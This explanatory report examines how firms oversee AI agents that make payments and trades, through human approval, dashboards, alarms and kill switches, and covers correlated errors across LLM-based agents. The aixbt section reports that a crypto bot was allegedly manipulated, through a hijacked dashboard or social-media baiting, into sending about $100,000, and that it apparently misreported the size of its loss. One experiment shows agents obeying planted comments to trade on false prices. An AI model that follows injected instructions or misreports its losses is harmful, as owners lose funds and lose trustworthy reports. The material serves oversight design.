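The trader overrode the warnings and clicked "OK" on the confirmation. Of the 711 warnings, 65 concerned hard blocks, which no trader could override, and these stopped $248 billion of the order. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss together with a single click. One soft block was meant to flag any basket of shares worth more than $100 million. Because of the missing price data, its message was only that the total could not be found. The Prudential Regulation Authority said the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to read it.

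The pop-up with 711 warnings appeared at 08:56, and the orders began to reach the execution system at 08:56:40. The trader therefore dealt with the warnings and the final confirmation in at most 40 seconds, without reading the warnings. Reading them at two seconds each would have taken about 24 minutes.

Habit probably contributed too. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk had closed the same kind of pop-up, even though it described the exact problem, and sent an order with unintended price limits. The trader explained that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. In August 2020, the firm's internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks.

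People whose job was to watch for such errors also missed this one. The desk that normally monitored internal orders had handed that work to another desk because of staff leave, and the second desk did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader had noticed the error at 09:07, when a separate risk system showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction, and cancelled at 09:10 after several attempts.

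By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million. The damage would have been much greater if the software hadn't divided the orders into small pieces to sell over the day and suspended most of them automatically.

The trader was confirming their own order. An independent reviewer might have been less likely to see what they expected to see, but would have had no more time to read the same 711 warnings. Lack of time is a weaker explanation for missing the error in the final box, which contained little more than the number of orders and a total more than 3,000 times the intended one. By then the trader had already checked a figure of 58 million and thought the size was right.

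### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, tracking a target while monitoring several gauges. Half had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The aid was usually right, but it occasionally missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. When it missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, while students without it responded correctly to the same events 97 percent of the time. When it gave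 a wrong instruction, students followed the instruction in about two thirds of cases, although the gauges contradicted it.

The participants were students in a simulator, so the percentages don't carry over to payments. But the setup resembles approval, because an agent that submits a payment for approval is in effect recommending it. If the agent is nearly always right, the reviewer can reasonably trust it and has little reason to open the invoice. In later work, the same group found that two people working together were about as prone to automation bias as one. Holding participants accountable for their accuracy reduced the bias, which supports the FSB's advice to reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions.

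Rare errors make the job harder still. At the example's rate of 0.2 percent, or one wrong payment in 500, a reviewer who checks 500 payments has a 37 percent chance of being sent no wrong ones (0.998 to the power of 500). A reviewer who checks 60 payments a day gets through 1,500 in five working weeks, and the chance that none of those are wrong is still 5 percent. On average, one reviewer in a team of 20 would therefore work for five weeks without being sent a wrong payment.

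People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on luggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in 100 did. When tools were rare, they also stopped searching sooner, which is a sensible way to save effort if there is usually nothing to find.

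Other researchers objected that many of these misses were hasty key presses, which volunteers could correct when given the chance. Wolfe and colleagues then ran more experiments with luggage-like images, and people still missed many targets even when they could correct their answers. Checking an invoice is a different task because the reviewer compares two numbers instead of searching a picture. But wrong payments, at 0.2 percent, are one-fifth as common as the rarest targets in the 2005 experiment, so reviewers can't be expected to stay alert on their own.

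### Willingness to refuse

A reviewer who notices something odd still has to act on it. Refusing a transaction is often unpleasant because the supplier complains about a late payment, a colleague has to find the paperwork, and the agent may submit the same request again. The reviewer also knows that most suspicions are unfounded.

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 payments, of which two are wrong. The reviewer catches 60 percent of errors and mistakenly refuses 1 percent of correct payments. On average, the reviewer correctly refuses 1.2 payments and wrongly refuses about 10, so nearly nine in ten refusals are mistaken. If a manager complains about each mistaken refusal, the reviewer will learn to approve doubtful payments. The reviewer may still be worth keeping, because by the earlier estimate, reviewing 1,000 payments of $20,000 each saves about $19,000, enough to pay for many phone calls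 to suppliers.

The best figures on how often people approve AI agents' requests concern coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer and ask permission before they edit a file or run a command. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of such requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it also found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving actions towards monitoring the agent, and not simply stopped paying attention.

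How people review an AI agent's requests to edit files is a poor guide to how they review payments. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, and may see dozens of requests in an afternoon, most of them harmless. Someone approving a $20,000 transfer might look more carefully, though the case of the Citigroup trader shows that a large sum doesn't guarantee careful review.

It is tempting to read a 93 percent approval rate as proof that people click without thinking. It isn't, because the rate depends mostly on how many requests deserve refusal. If 7 percent of the coding agent's requests were bad, the users might have refused exactly those. If 20 percent were bad, they let through at least 13 of every 20 bad requests. For payments, where errors are much rarer, the approval rate says even less:

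| Reviewer | Wrong payments stopped, out of 2 in 1,000 | Approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 100% |
| Catches 60% of errors, no false alarms | 1.2 | 99.88% |
| Catches every error, no false alarms | 2 | 99.80% |
| Catches 60% of errors, refuses 1% of correct payments | 1.2 | 98.88% |

The approval rates of a perfect reviewer and one who never looks differ by only a fifth of a percentage point. The reviewer in the last row has the lowest approval rate but stops fewer errors than the perfect one. A firm that set its reviewers a target for refusals would mainly get more false alarms. The FSB's draft advice to investigate cases where people always approve is reasonable, but the investigation needs evidence other than the approval rate.

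### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A firm can test its reviewers by putting payments it knows to be wrong into the queue and counting how many they stop. Airport security does something similar when software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. The payment software would give each planted payment a mark that reviewers can't see and discard the payment after the decision, so that no money moves even if someone approves it.

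A firm needs about 92 planted errors to estimate a catch rate of about 60 percent to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. Reviewing them costs $460 at $5 per review. Waiting for 92 genuine errors would take about 46,000 payments, or three years of work for someone who reviews 60 a day. The firm would then have to recheck all 46,000 payments to find the errors the reviewer missed. If the firm plants one error in every 50 payments, the same reviewer gets through all 92 planted errors in less than four months.

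The planted errors have to resemble real ones, such as a misplaced decimal point, an invoice that the firm paid last month, or a familiar supplier with new bank details. A payment of $5 million to "Test Supplier" would be too obvious to show whether reviewers catch real mistakes. It would also help to have the agent write its usual confident summary for each error, to test whether reviewers look past it. But the test can't include mistakes that nobody at the firm has thought of. Citibank's three reviewers might have done well on a test of misread amounts and still have sent the Revlon payment, because whoever designed the test might have misunderstood the software in the same way they did.

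Planting errors will probably also make reviewers more alert, because they will see a wrong payment every day instead of every eight working days. A short test is therefore likely to overstate how well they do the rest of the year. If the firm plants errors permanently, the extra alertness becomes a benefit. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards.

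### Can better design rescue approval?

Both British regulators thought that Citigroup's main protection should have been a hard limit on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had had one since 2013, and the FCA concluded that such a limit would have prevented the incident. Defenders of human approval can argue that the people in these cases had poor tools, and that firms should improve the tools before giving up on the people. The regulators partly agree. The FCA called Citigroup's pop-up poorly designed and criticized the firm for letting traders override its warnings without reading them.

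A better display would show the few facts that matter alongside what is normal. Instead of 711 warnings, the trader could have seen one line: "You are selling $444 billion. Your usual limit is $100 million." For the Revlon payment, the screen could have shown the total leaving the bank next to the $7.8 million that was due. At Bybit, the signers had a second display on a hardware device, a separate gadget that stores the keys for signing. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an analyst, Fierman, who says they approved the transaction without verifying the full details on that device. A separate device is a sound idea because an attacker who controls the website may not control the device. But it only helps if people read it and it describes the transaction in terms they can understand. The final confirmation at Citigroup was short and legible and accurately showed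 what the system was about to send, but the trader still clicked "OK".

One way to make people read a number is to ask them to type it. If the system had asked the trader for the intended sale amount before showing its total, it could have compared $58 million with $196 billion and stopped the order. For the timber invoice, an employee copying the amount from the original document would enter $1,850, and the software would detect that this didn't match the agent's proposed payment of $18,500. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so a firm would want to reserve it for large or irreversible payments.

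Confirming the payee independently can catch a payment to the wrong account. If an invoice from a timber merchant lists new bank details, an employee can call the merchant on a number from an old invoice to confirm them. Many banks in Britain and the EU also check whether the name on a payment matches the name on the account. These checks work because they use information that someone forging an invoice doesn't control. The name check is weaker, since a thief may open an account under a similar name or persuade the payer to ignore a mismatch. Neither check would have prevented Citibank's large overpayment to lenders, because the payees were correct and the error was in the amount.

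The remaining proposal is to ask people less often, and about more serious matters. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments, of which 20 are wrong. Inattentive reviewers who check every payment might catch 10 of the errors. If good triggers select 1,000 payments that contain 12 of the errors, about one in 83 of the payments reviewed will be wrong, instead of one in 500. If reviewers catch 10 of those 12, the firm stops as many errors while reviewing a tenth as many payments.

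Those figures are invented, and the scheme depends on how well the triggers pick out payments with errors. If the 1,000 reviewed payments contained only four of the 20 errors, reviewers could catch at most four, and the other 16 would go out unreviewed. A firm could estimate how many errors its triggers miss by checking a random sample of the payments it plans to stop reviewing.

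## Watching agents on a dashboard and stopping them in time

Payments that meet none of a firm's triggers go out without anyone's approval. The firm can still have an employee watch these payments as the agent makes them, usually on a dashboard, and stop the agent if something looks wrong. But the agent keeps spending while the employee works out whether there is a problem.

### What a dashboard shows

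A dashboard summarizes what the agents are doing now and how that compares with what they normally do. For a firm that pays bills through agents, it might look like this:

| What the dashboard shows | Example | Possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions: what the agents have paid, bought or sold so far | $38,000 paid today | A normal day, or a fault |
| Totals against limits | $38,000 of a $40,000 daily limit, at 10 a.m. | An agent paying far too fast |
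| Refusals | 14 rejected payments in the past hour, normally one | A stuck agent, or an attacker trying out amounts |
| Deviations from normal | 25 payments since 9 a.m., normally six | Duplicates, or a real rush of invoices |

An employee who approves payments has to decide on each one. An employee watching a dashboard gets no such prompt, and most of the time the right response is to do nothing. If that employee steps away, the agent keeps paying, whereas payments that need approval wait until the approver returns.

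A dashboard can also show what an agent does before it pays. The FSB's June draft advised firms to track which tools and data an agent uses, because unusual access may mean the agent is straying from its task. If the furniture maker's agent started reading payroll records, an employee could stop it before any money moved.

### How response time turns into losses

The cost of a fault depends on how fast the agent loses money and how long people take to stop it:

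loss before the stop = loss per minute × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose an online shop lets an agent issue refunds, and a fault makes it send 20 undeserved refunds of $50 each minute, so the shop loses $1,000 a minute. An employee notices after 12 minutes, spends six minutes asking colleagues whether the refunds belong to a promotion, and takes another two to find the control that stops the agent. By then the shop has lost $20,000. If the agent worked ten times as fast, the employee would have to notice, check, and stop it within two minutes to keep the loss the same.

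A minute saved at any stage is worth $1,000, but the cost of saving it varies. Noticing a problem sooner may require better software or more staff. The shop could eliminate the six minutes of asking around with a written rule that lets the employee stop the agent first and ask afterwards.

The formula assumes that money leaves at a steady rate and that the firm recovers none of it. It doesn't help when an agent can empty an account in one transfer, which only approval or a hard limit protects against.

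### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a faulty update to its order router, which was conventional software, not an AI agent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

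Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked. On the eighth server, a setting meant to switch on the new code instead activated an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the rest. As a result, Power Peg kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

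The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

If Knight lost money at an even rate, it lost about $10.2 million a minute. Stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to $51 million and saved about $409 million. The rate was probably uneven, because Knight's staff made the fault worse partway through, and the first five minutes may have cost less than $51 million. The final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions.

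Knight could have noticed the fault before losing any money. From about 8:01 a.m., well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account on PMON, Knight's main risk dashboard. But PMON didn't display the account's limit, sent no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large ones came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't linked to the router, and positions growing at an even rate would have passed it in less than a second.

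Staff therefore spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. That activated Power Peg on those servers too, and more customer orders set off the same fault. The SEC criticized Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under its rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

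At Citigroup in 2022, most of the delay came before the trader noticed the mistake. Knight's staff knew almost immediately that something was wrong, and mainly needed a reason to disconnect the router without waiting to understand the cause.

Disconnecting the router would have disrupted customers who relied on it, and it handled at least 1 percent of all trading in listed American shares. But suppose staff had thought there was only a one-in-ten chance of a real fault, and that finding out would take ten minutes. At $10.2 million a minute, waiting would have cost an average of $10.2 million (0.1 × 10 × $10.2 million), so disconnecting at once would have been the better choice unless it cost more than that.

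Nobody at Knight knew the loss per minute at the time, and people are bad at such estimates under pressure. A firm can decide beforehand when to disconnect a system. For example, it could tell staff to disconnect any system whose account exceeds ten times its limit, even if they can't explain the excess, and promise not to blame them for a false alarm.

### Setting an alarm

Someone watching a screen for hours will miss things, so a dashboard needs alarms. A more sensitive alarm catches faults earlier but also goes off more often when nothing is wrong.

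Suppose a firm has ten agents working around the clock. Each pays out an average of $50,000 an hour, and the hourly totals follow a bell curve, with about two thirds between $40,000 and $60,000. The software checks each agent's total at the end of every hour. Then a fault makes one agent pay out an extra $25,000 an hour.

| Alarm level per agent | False alarms across all ten agents | Chance of catching the fault in a given hour | Average loss before the alarm |
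| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $70,000 | 5 or 6 a day | 69% | $36,000 |
| $80,000 | One every three days | 31% | $81,000 |
| $90,000 | One every four months | 7% | $374,000 |

If each false alarm costs $500 in interrupted work and checking, the lowest setting costs about $2,600 a day more than the middle one. It saves $45,000 per fault, so it saves money overall only if faults happen more than about once every two and a half weeks. If faults happen once a year, staff will deal with about 2,000 false alarms for every real one. They will probably start dismissing alarms unread, as the Citigroup trader did with the pop-up, and the 69 percent figure will no longer mean much.

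Real payments don't fit a bell curve neatly. Bills bunch at the end of the month, so an alarm based on the average hour would go off every payday. Comparing each hour with the same hour of earlier paydays avoids many false alarms. A firm can also set two alarm levels. At $70,000 the software alerts an employee to check when convenient, and at $90,000 it phones someone with the authority to stop the agent.

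An alarm also has to reach a person who knows what to do about it. Knight's emails averaged more than one a minute and included the name of the faulty function. One message telling the right engineer to keep the router disconnected until someone had found the cause would have been more useful than all 97.

### Ordinary transactions with an abnormal total

Knight did check individual orders. One control limited how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but it didn't apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. Even if it had applied, it might not have caught the fault, because the problem was the number of orders, and any order at a normal price would have passed.

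The SEC pointed out that Knight lacked a simple check comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Knight made about 19,000 trades for each of the 212 customer orders. For an agent that pays bills, the equivalent check is to compare payments with invoices. If 40 invoices arrive and 43 payments go out, something is wrong, even if each payment looks fine on its own.

The way a dashboard groups payments also affects whether someone watching it will notice a problem. Suppose a company has twelve branches, each with its own agent, and each agent pays the same fraudulent supplier $4,000, which is below a $5,000 threshold. A dashboard with one row per agent would show twelve ordinary rows, while one with a row per supplier would show $48,000 going to a business nobody had heard of a week earlier. The company can't display every grouping, so it has to guess in advance which totals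 will matter.

Some patterns extend beyond a single firm. The Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which brings together people from banks, technology companies and universities, discussed this in June 2026. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that one working group distinguished failures that spread within minutes, such as after an outage at a shared provider, from errors that spread gradually across firms. These gradual errors might become apparent only when someone compares the firms. Members of another group suggested that firms voluntarily report the outputs of their AI systems. Such reports might reveal a small mistake that many firms share, but are unlikely to do so in time to stop a payment.

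### The dashboard as a target

A dashboard that can control an agent is attractive to thieves. In March 2025, aixbt, a bot that posts commentary on crypto markets, lost about 55 ether, then worth roughly $100,000. The money came from what its operators called a simulation wallet, which held real ether even though they used it for model portfolios. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that aixbt's maintainer blamed an intruder who gained access to the dashboard and queued two malicious replies, which led the bot to send the money.

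It isn't certain that the attacker used the dashboard, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* treats this as an allegation. The Block noted that no detailed technical explanation was available and thought the attacker might have used social media posts to coax the bot into paying. The bot's own account posted that it had been "baited", which its maintainer denied. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* points out the contradiction and questions whether aixbt was an autonomous agent. The bot's post is weak evidence, since it also seems to have understated the loss as 30 ether.

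If the maintainer is right, the weakness was that a single login let someone both watch the agent and give it instructions. An employee who monitors payments needs to see and stop them, but not create them. An intruder who got hold of a login restricted to those two actions could disrupt the firm's payments, sometimes seriously, but couldn't steal anything with it. Restarting an agent or raising its limits should require a separate login, preferably with a second person's agreement.

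An intruder might also change what the dashboard displays, as the Bybit thieves did with the signers' screen. The firm can guard against this by comparing the dashboard's totals with balances it gets directly from the bank. Neither this comparison nor faster monitoring would have helped aixbt much, because it reportedly lost the money through just two instructions. Keeping a smaller balance in the wallet would have limited the loss.

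### Can people keep up?

The Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants thought the rise of AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted firms to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can bring about.

Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium took a similar view in February 2026, saying that keeping a human in the loop might become "increasingly strained" as firms move agents from back offices into markets, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). In June they observed that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, although it may not be practical everywhere. These are members' opinions and not the Bank's policy, but CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* reports that Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said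 much the same that month.

For now, most firms limit what agents can do on their own. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, in which 80 percent of respondents used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46 percent had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all uses of agents in finance, so the share of firms that let agents make payments could be much smaller.

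The best argument for monitoring is that it can cover far more transactions than approval can. At five minutes per payment, one person can approve 12 payments an hour. A firm whose agents make 10,000 payments a day would need more than 100 people working eight-hour days to approve them all. At $60 an hour, keeping one person at a dashboard day and night costs about $10,000 a week, as much as approving 2,000 payments.

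That comparison covers only wages. Someone watching a dashboard would almost certainly miss a single $18,500 payment for an $1,850 invoice among 10,000 others, whereas an approver with the invoice in hand might catch it. Monitoring works better against repeated faults, because each repetition makes the total more unusual. It can also reveal patterns that an approver who sees one payment at a time would miss, such as twelve branches paying the same new supplier.

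Banks already monitor for fraud on a scale no team of approvers could match. The FSB describes a large bank whose AI systems monitored more than 80 million signals a day, or over 900 a second. The bank then added an agent that looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules to detect them. Human analysts approve every rule before it takes effect, so one decision can apply to millions of payments. In the first half of its 2026 financial year, the bank's fraud losses were more than 20 percent lower than a year earlier. The FSB says the agent helped, but does not estimate how much losses would have fallen without it.

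Spotting an agent's mistakes may be harder than spotting fraud, because firms have fewer past cases to learn from. The FSB warns in its draft that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them. As firms use more agents, the FSB considers it impractical for people to monitor the agents' decisions in real time, so staff may notice a problem too late. One Consortium member thought firms might need to monitor the individual parts of an AI system in real time, not just its final output. In practice, the person at the dashboard will mostly respond to alarms from other software, so the quality of their monitoring depends on the quality of those alarms.

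Agents may also leave less time to respond. Business Quarter reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, is concerned that agents could move deposits and investments faster. In February, Consortium members worried that agents could make decisions so quickly that kill switches, which let a person stop an agent or a group of agents, would be hard to use in time. Some also feared that a kill switch could do harm by shutting off a system that other payments depend on.

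That fear gives staff a reason to hesitate, and hesitation was expensive at Knight. A partial stop makes the decision easier. The FSB's draft includes controls that hand an agent's work back to people gradually instead of shutting everything down. A payments team could, for example, pause all payments to new suppliers while wages and rent still go out. An employee who isn't sure whether an alarm is real will pause those payments much sooner than they would stop the payroll.

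## Why errors by many agents arrive together

The furniture maker's $5,000 threshold is based on an average of one wrong payment in 500. A firm could have that average with a few mistakes every day, or with hardly any for months and then many in a single morning. The pattern depends on whether the errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together because the agents share a model, data, an instruction, software or a market signal.

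### Shared faults, shared reactions and contagion

A shared fault is a single cause that makes many transactions wrong at once. Suppose 300 firms rent the same agent to pay their invoices. After an overnight update, its model starts treating credit notes as invoices, although a credit note reduces what a firm owes. The next morning, agents at all 300 firms start paying suppliers amounts they should have deducted. Ordinary software has failed in the same way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) cites this as a case where a patch itself caused disruption.

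In a shared reaction, many agents respond to the same event at once, though each may be working as its designers intended. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. Conventional automated trading software acted on that one unverified headline, and $136 billion of market value vanished within minutes, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026).

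Contagion occurs when one agent's action creates a problem for the next. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, give an example that involved no AI agents. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day. Each had an understandable reason to withdraw, but together they sped up the bank's asset sales and helped push it towards failure. An agent that holds back a payment can also spread trouble, because the payee may then be unable to pay someone else.

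Approval can catch a shared fault, because each payment is wrong by itself and an employee who opens the credit note may notice. It helps much less with the other two causes. An employee asked to approve a withdrawal from a shaky bank would be right to say yes, and so would the employees of every other depositor.

The causes can also combine. A bad price feed might lead 50 trading agents to sell by mistake, and 500 others with correct prices might then sell because the market is falling. Fixing the feed would stop the first 50 but not necessarily the rest.

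### What an average error rate hides

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 payments a day, of which 20 are wrong on average. If the errors are independent, meaning that one wrong payment makes no other payment more likely to be wrong, the daily count stays close to 20. Its standard deviation, roughly its typical distance from the average, is about 4.5. The company would see a day with more than 40 errors about once a century.

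A second company has the same average, but on one day in 100 a shared fault spoils 10 percent of its payments.

| | Independent errors | Shared fault on one day in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average errors per day | 20 | 20 |
| Errors on an ordinary day | About 20 | About 10 |
| Errors on a fault day | No such days | About 1,000 |
| Correlation between two payments on the same day | 0 | About 0.05 |
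| Standard deviation of the daily count | About 4.5 | About 99 |

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, follows from this formula:

Var = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of payments, p the chance that a payment is wrong, and ρ (rho) the correlation between the errors of any two payments on the same day. The term before the square brackets is the variance for independent errors, 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.998, or about 20. The factor in brackets accounts for the correlation between each payment's error and those of the 9,999 others. With the unrounded ρ of 0.0486, this factor is about 487, so the variance is about 9,720 and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 99.

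In this example, even a correlation of 0.05 means that once the company finds one wrong payment, the chance that any other payment from that day is wrong rises from 0.2 percent to about 5 percent. An employee who finds an error therefore has good reason to check the day's other payments before releasing more.

Making more payments doesn't average out the risk either. Dividing n by the term in brackets gives the effective number of independent payments, which is about 21 for this company and would still be about 21 if it made a million payments a day. The standard deviation of 99 is a poor guide to what staff will experience, because ordinary days have about 10 fewer errors than average and fault days about 980 more.

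The average error rate is also hard to measure. Over 90 days, the second company has a 40 percent chance of having no fault day. If it had none, it would count about 10 errors a day, conclude that one payment in 1,000 is wrong, and use the break-even formula to raise its approval threshold from about $5,250 to $10,600. On a fault day, when one payment in ten is wrong, a review would be worth its cost for any payment above about $104, and there could be far more of those than the staff can check.

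### How alike the mistakes of AI models are

Firms could reduce ρ by using different models, provided those models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so that two good models wouldn't seem alike just because both were usually right.

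When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A firm that buys from two vendors therefore can't be sure that it has two independent models.

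The comparison with chance makes the agreement look more surprising than it is, because some wrong options are tempting and people who don't know the answer would probably choose them too. The 60 percent measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it is not the ρ in the formula, which depends on how often they are wrong together.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of these applicants may have been weak candidates whom good judges should agree to reject, but the gap is large.

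An AI checker may repeat the paying agent's mistakes even if it runs on a different model. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers, it marked wrong answers as right if it had made the same mistake. Before relying on a checking model, a firm should test it on invoices that its paying agent has already misread.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value. What remained was more alike among more capable models. Averaging over any number of models could not bring the variance of this remainder below 0.010, about half the 0.021 of a single model. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how alike they were, but seven models form only 21 pairs, too few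 to settle the matter.

When their information was right, acting alike helped agents in a simulated market move the price towards its true value more effectively than random traders did. Ross and colleagues then showed every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only AI agents in the market, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured obedience to a bad source.

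### A bank run among agents

Fu and colleagues tested contagion in a set of simulations called FRAIL. In the bank run simulation, fifteen agents each have a deposit. In each of twelve rounds, they can withdraw it at face value or leave it in, and those who stay to the end receive 1.114 for every 1.000 deposited if the bank survives. The bank has little cash, and once that is gone it has to sell assets early, getting 0.85 for what would have been worth 1.131 at the end. By these figures, it can pay out a little over half of its deposits before becoming insolvent, and the depositors do best if they all stay.

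Fu and colleagues designed a game in which fifteen AI agents acted as a bank's depositors. The agents couldn't talk to one another and saw only the bank's totals from the previous round. They ran it five times with each of seven models, using the same model for all fifteen agents, and the bank failed in 27 of the 35 runs. It survived every run with a DeepSeek model and failed every run with four of the others. In a second game, eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets would pay out later, and the borrower defaulted in 29 of 35 runs. Nobody had instructed the agents in either game to cause harm.

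Fu and colleagues then let depositors form a coalition whose members had to keep their money in the bank unless they gave notice. The bank's failure rate fell to 26 percent. Across the games, 82 percent of runs succeeded when agents had committed more than 45 percent of the funds within three rounds, compared with 37 percent when they had committed 10 percent or less.

The 77 percent doesn't predict how often real banks would fail. Fu and colleagues designed the game so that the bank could survive or fail, and the instructions reminded agents that heavy withdrawals might indicate risk. The bank can also fail under these rules without any panic. Each agent gave a probability of leaving, and the software used that probability to decide at random whether it left. An agent that gives 7 percent in each of the twelve rounds has a 58 percent chance of leaving at some point. Fifteen such agents would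 make the bank fail about half the time without reacting to one another.

Contagion probably contributed too, because the stated probability of withdrawing rose towards 53 percent over the rounds. The bank still failed in 17 of 20 runs when Fu and colleagues gave it more cash and more profitable assets.

### Shared advice and synchronized selling

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) studied shared reactions among agents that manage savings, using a simulation with past returns of 20 large American companies. Each client's agent formed an opinion on the shares, checked the client's risk and traded. The agents followed fixed rules and did not run on language models. Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on the results of Ross and colleagues, so the study does not independently confirm those results.

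In September 2026 one provider had 80.5 percent of worldwide chatbot use. Kohli calculated that, at that concentration, the agents' opinions are equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients the agents serve. This assumes that clients' personal circumstances account for 40 percent of the variation in opinions. If they account for 90 percent, the same formula gives about 12 investors.

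The market-wide falls in the simulation, however, came from automatic risk rules rather than similar opinions. Many agents sold shares when prices became more volatile or when a client had lost 15 percent. They saw the same prices, so they tended to sell at the same time. Shared opinions crowd clients into the same shares without changing their total holdings much, because an agent that likes one share usually sells another to buy it.

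When agents managed 5 percent of the market, their own trading pushed it down by more than about 1.4 percent in only one five-day period in 100. Kohli used the size of this rare fall to measure the damage. Some of the remedies worked much better than others.

| Remedy | Change in the severe fall |
| --- | --- |
| Ten equal model providers | No measurable change |
| Random variation added to each agent's opinions | Up to 12% larger |
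| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Capping the agents' combined trading during a rush | 35% smaller |
| Giving agents different risk settings | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

With different risk settings, one client's agent might start selling after a loss of 11 percent and another's after 18 percent. Every client still has a risk limit, but the agents no longer all sell on the same day. When all three measures were combined, clients bore no measurable cost, and the cap on trading applied on fewer than 1 percent of days because the other two measures had already spread out the selling.

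Using several providers limited the harm when one provider's agents shared a fault. Kohli gave false, pessimistic information to the agents of one provider for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05 percent if that provider served 80 percent of agents, but by 0.19 percent if it was one of ten equal providers. When all providers received the false information, using several made no difference. Similarly, if a firm split its payments evenly between agents from two providers, a bad update from one provider would spoil at most half the payments, but a false entry in a supplier database that both agents read could mislead both.

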